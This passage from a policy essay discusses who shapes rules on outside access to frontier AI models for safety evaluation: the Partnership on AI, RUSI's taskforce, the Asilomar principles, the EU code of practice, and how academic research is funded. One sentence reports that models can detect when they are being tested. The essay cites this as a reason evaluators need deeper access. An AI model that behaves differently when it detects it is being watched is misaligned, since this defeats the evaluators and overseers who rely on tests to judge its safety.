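The suspicion that companies control these groups has some basis. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the founders of the Partnership on AI. The Partnership began its work on publication after OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, and OpenAI co-hosted an early discussion of the subject even though its own decision had caused the argument. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, left the Partnership in 2020 because it had not seen membership change how the companies behaved. It left before the publication recommendations came out, but its complaint is serious and came from an insider.

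Google paid for RUSI's taskforce, and the taskforce's terms suited a company worried about theft, but the results were not especially convenient for developers. At a follow-up event on 12 May 2026, participants concluded that testing through an API was no longer enough for the most advanced models. Hurel reports that deeper access might have to include a model's raw reasoning and internal representations, partly because models can detect when someone is testing them. The taskforce's paper also recommends that a multistakeholder coalition, rather than an industry body, should preferably handle the sharing of information about security incidents. Google's funding may have influenced which question the taskforce asked, but the paper did not recommend that developers keep outsiders away.

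The Asilomar process gave companies the smallest role of the five. *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), the conference programme from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists 42 speakers, moderators and discussion leaders, of whom one worked for OpenAI and one for Google DeepMind. The resulting principles are correspondingly demanding and state that companies' legal, financial and institutional obligations should reflect the overriding priority of preventing extinction. However, a company that had no part in writing the principles can ignore them without consequence.

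Defenders of industry's role argue that developers have the most relevant information. Industry produced 87 of the notable AI models of 2025 and academia produced one, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026). *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, and therefore proposes a standing forum where developers and outside security experts decide together which capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits.

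This is a good reason to include developers in the discussions, but a weaker reason to let them write the text. A developer can explain what its model does without deciding how much access a critic should get. Herzog and colleagues themselves note that industry has often stopped short of restricting its own commercially valuable models, and that weapons experts are needed to judge when a new capability becomes a concrete danger.

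### Where the academics are

Academics are sometimes absent from discussions in which they have the most at stake. Hurel and colleagues describe participants from civil society, government and the private sector, but do not mention universities. Some academics did contribute, including Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, Madeline Carr of University College London and Robert Trager of Oxford, who are named in the acknowledgements. For future initiatives on secure access, Hurel and colleagues recommend including developers, companies that deploy AI, and evaluators from the assurance sector, and suggest that conveners consider inviting regulators. This recommendation does not mention universities, although a university might have to meet whatever security standards these groups write.

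Academics were in the majority at Asilomar. Sixteen of the 25 people on the programme came from the host institution and nine from other universities. But most specialised in weapons or security policy, and such specialists may never have had to get an account unblocked or persuade an ethics committee that a model is not a human subject. A high share of academics therefore does not guarantee that anyone will speak for those who run experiments on frontier models.

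Consultation also does not guarantee lasting influence. In September 2024, academics and civil society leaders gave their views to the US AI Safety Institute, as recorded in the Institute for Advanced Study's *US AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024). The following year, the government renamed the institute and refocused it on national security. The academics had no way to hold the renamed institute to anything it had accepted before.

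Scholars from poorer countries have even less influence. Participants in RUSI's follow-up event called for involvement beyond Western institutions. In February 2025, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative held a workshop on biosecurity and AI during the Paris AI summit. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop's participants as coming from advanced industrial economies. A convener can partly correct this by paying for travel and holding meetings online, as RUSI did. But lecturers who have to fit the work around their teaching will still have less time for it than staff whom a large company assigns to comment on every draft.

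### Vague words at the hard points

Groups that need everyone's agreement tend to choose words that everyone can accept. Hurel and colleagues note that the EU code's phrase "sufficient access" is ambiguous, but they don't define it. They recommend that others clarify "adequate access" and call a single definition "challenging, but not impossible". The May event was about what counts as sufficient and appropriate access, but it also ended without a shared working definition.

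The Asilomar conference had a similar outcome. Its programme included a question about how to improve red teaming, but the seven principles do not mention red teaming or outside testers. They state that developers should assess emerging capabilities before release, but do not specify who checks the assessment or what result should stop the release. Participants in the RAND workshop were more specific in one respect: they wanted measurable thresholds that would trigger action. However, they did not set any, and their last recommendation was to keep collaborating.

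The best argument for this work is that people need shared terms before they can negotiate details. A university can't negotiate for 20 days of grey-box access if the developer thinks "grey-box" means something else. RUSI's taskforce used the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues had proposed, which made it more likely that others would use the same terms. Groups can also revise early wording as they learn more, and the Asilomar secretariat describes its principles as open to refinement.

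This defence is convincing for a group's first paper but less so for its third. The EU code shows that a large group can agree on numbers, such as its normal limit of 30 business days on delaying an evaluator's findings. Its drafters had advantages that RUSI lacked, though, including a legal deadline and the authority to produce a text despite some participants' objections.

### What changed in the EU code

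The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the code, which began in September 2024. The roughly 1,000 participants included developers, academics, civil society organisations and copyright holders. Independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, among them Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna. Developers could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs as well as the general meetings. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code followed in July, about two months late.

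Developers had a direct conflict of interest over outside evaluation. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but its preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing". A developer could reasonably conclude that it was allowed to do all the testing itself. That would be cheaper, and no outsider could delay a release by finding something alarming.

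The third draft would have removed most of that freedom. Before releasing a model, developers would have had to get independent external assessments of its systemic risks, including tests of the model, unless they could show that it was sufficiently safe. Industry groups objected that the AI Act did not require this. The final code still required developers to have their models evaluated externally, with exceptions, but no longer required the outside evaluators to assess systemic risk.

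The difference matters because a test result doesn't show whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose outside evaluators have a model attack a practice network 50 times, and it succeeds 12 times. Under the third draft, the evaluators could also have been asked to judge whether the developer's safeguards and monitoring were good enough for a model with that ability. Under the final code, they report the result and the developer makes that judgement, which the AI Office can later challenge.

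The drafts do not show whether industry pressure caused the change. The drafters also had a practical reason to narrow the task, since few organisations could assess a company's whole approach to risk. Hurel and colleagues note that the AI Act recognises that the evaluation sector is still maturing. The companies also did not get everything they might have wanted, since the final code bans retaliation against evaluators. Meta did not sign even this version, and a stricter code might have lost other developers. The chairs may have made a sensible bargain, but it reduced the role of outside evaluators.

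### Whether voluntary rules last

Voluntary promises are most likely to fail when keeping them becomes burdensome. The UK's AI Security Institute lost early access to some American models, and Apollo Research got less than the "employee-like access" OpenAI had promised. None of the five groups set up these arrangements, but guidance without legal force would face the same pressures.

Companies keep some voluntary promises. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, every member of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit the following February, and all of them did. The promise had a deadline, and anyone could check whether a company had met it. It was also fairly cheap to keep, because publishing a framework costs much less than delaying a profitable model to comply with it.

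Supporters of voluntary rules often cite software security, where laws eventually required what had begun as voluntary good practice. Researchers and companies had coordinated the disclosure of flaws for decades before the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered civilian federal agencies in 2020 to publish policies for receiving reports. When EU legislators required manufacturers of products with digital elements to have a disclosure policy, in the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, they could copy a routine that many companies already knew how to follow.

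The comparison with software security is encouraging but imperfect. A company that receives a report of a software flaw can usually fix the product and keep selling it, whereas an outside evaluator might conclude that a model should not be on sale. Developers therefore have less reason to make outside evaluation routine voluntarily. Software security also took decades to get this far, and frontier models change every few months.

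In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws to stop people using AI to create biological weapons, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. A law that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage of being the only careful company. In July the European Commission published an action plan that promises a blueprint for structured access to advanced AI, including measures for when a provider withdraws access. The Paris Peace Forum cautions that the plan leaves open whether its instruments will support independent research or only regulatory testing and practical use. Legislators may well borrow terms from voluntary groups, so a university could find a definition in law that it was not consulted on.

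### Meetings about academic research itself

Several recent meetings have focused on what researchers should study. MINT Lab's *Sociotechnical AI Safety Retreat at Kioloa Coastal Campus* describes a May 2025 retreat, led by the philosopher Seth Lazar, where participants discussed the role of universities in AI safety. In April 2026 the US National Academies held a meeting on research priorities for securing AI systems, at the request of the National Science Foundation. The following month, more than 100 researchers from 13 countries met in Singapore to update a shared list of research problems, published as the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The list includes cyber evaluations hard enough to test the newest models. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) goes beyond research topics to call for legal protection and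 safe harbours for safety researchers.

The Paris Peace Forum and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, have come closest to convening people on how outsiders can do frontier-safety research. Their consultation covers only AI and cybersecurity. They held a round table in Paris in February 2026 and consulted researchers and funders in ten countries. The resulting paper quotes participants anonymously and doesn't give their number, so readers can't tell how widely each complaint was shared.

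Researchers described five obstacles. AI safety and cybersecurity specialists have no common way of modelling threats. Their tests are hard to reproduce, and developers decide who gets access to the best models. Few groups can afford enough computing power, and a team that runs out may wrongly conclude that a model can't do something. Few people have all the necessary skills, and companies offer them better pay and equipment than universities do.

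The Paris Peace Forum sees the way funders allocate money as a bigger problem than the total amount. It estimates that for every $400 invested in AI capabilities each year, philanthropists give about $1 to safety and security research, and almost none of that goes to work that combines AI and cybersecurity. The ratio is rough and leaves out what governments and companies spend on safety. The evidence that grants arrive too slowly is more telling. One American funder said that getting from a call for proposals to payment takes five months at best. In early 2026, the UK institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete unaided was doubling every 4.7 months. A team could therefore design a suitable test and find it too easy for the models by the time the grant arrived.

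The Forum proposes that researchers and funders agree on a joint list of priorities, which would first be presented at its November 2026 meeting. They would also look for faster ways to award money and try to build testing capacity in countries that now have little. The Forum describes several methods that funders have tried in other fields. Some funders reserve money for risky proposals or treat sharp disagreement between reviewers as a possible sign of originality. The Volkswagen Foundation has drawn lots among proposals that passed a quality threshold. A lottery would suit urgent studies of similar merit, but a funder should check before the draw that each team can contain its experiment.

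The Forum promises that companies, academics and public bodies will take part on equal terms, which will be difficult when the academics depend on the companies for models. The consultation concerns money and access, so it doesn't settle how a university should isolate an agent or who should review an experiment that has no human subjects. A group that addressed those questions would need members who run such experiments and members who have dealt with the consequences of one. It would also need funders, because they could make its rules a condition of their next round of grants without waiting for a law or a developer's consent.
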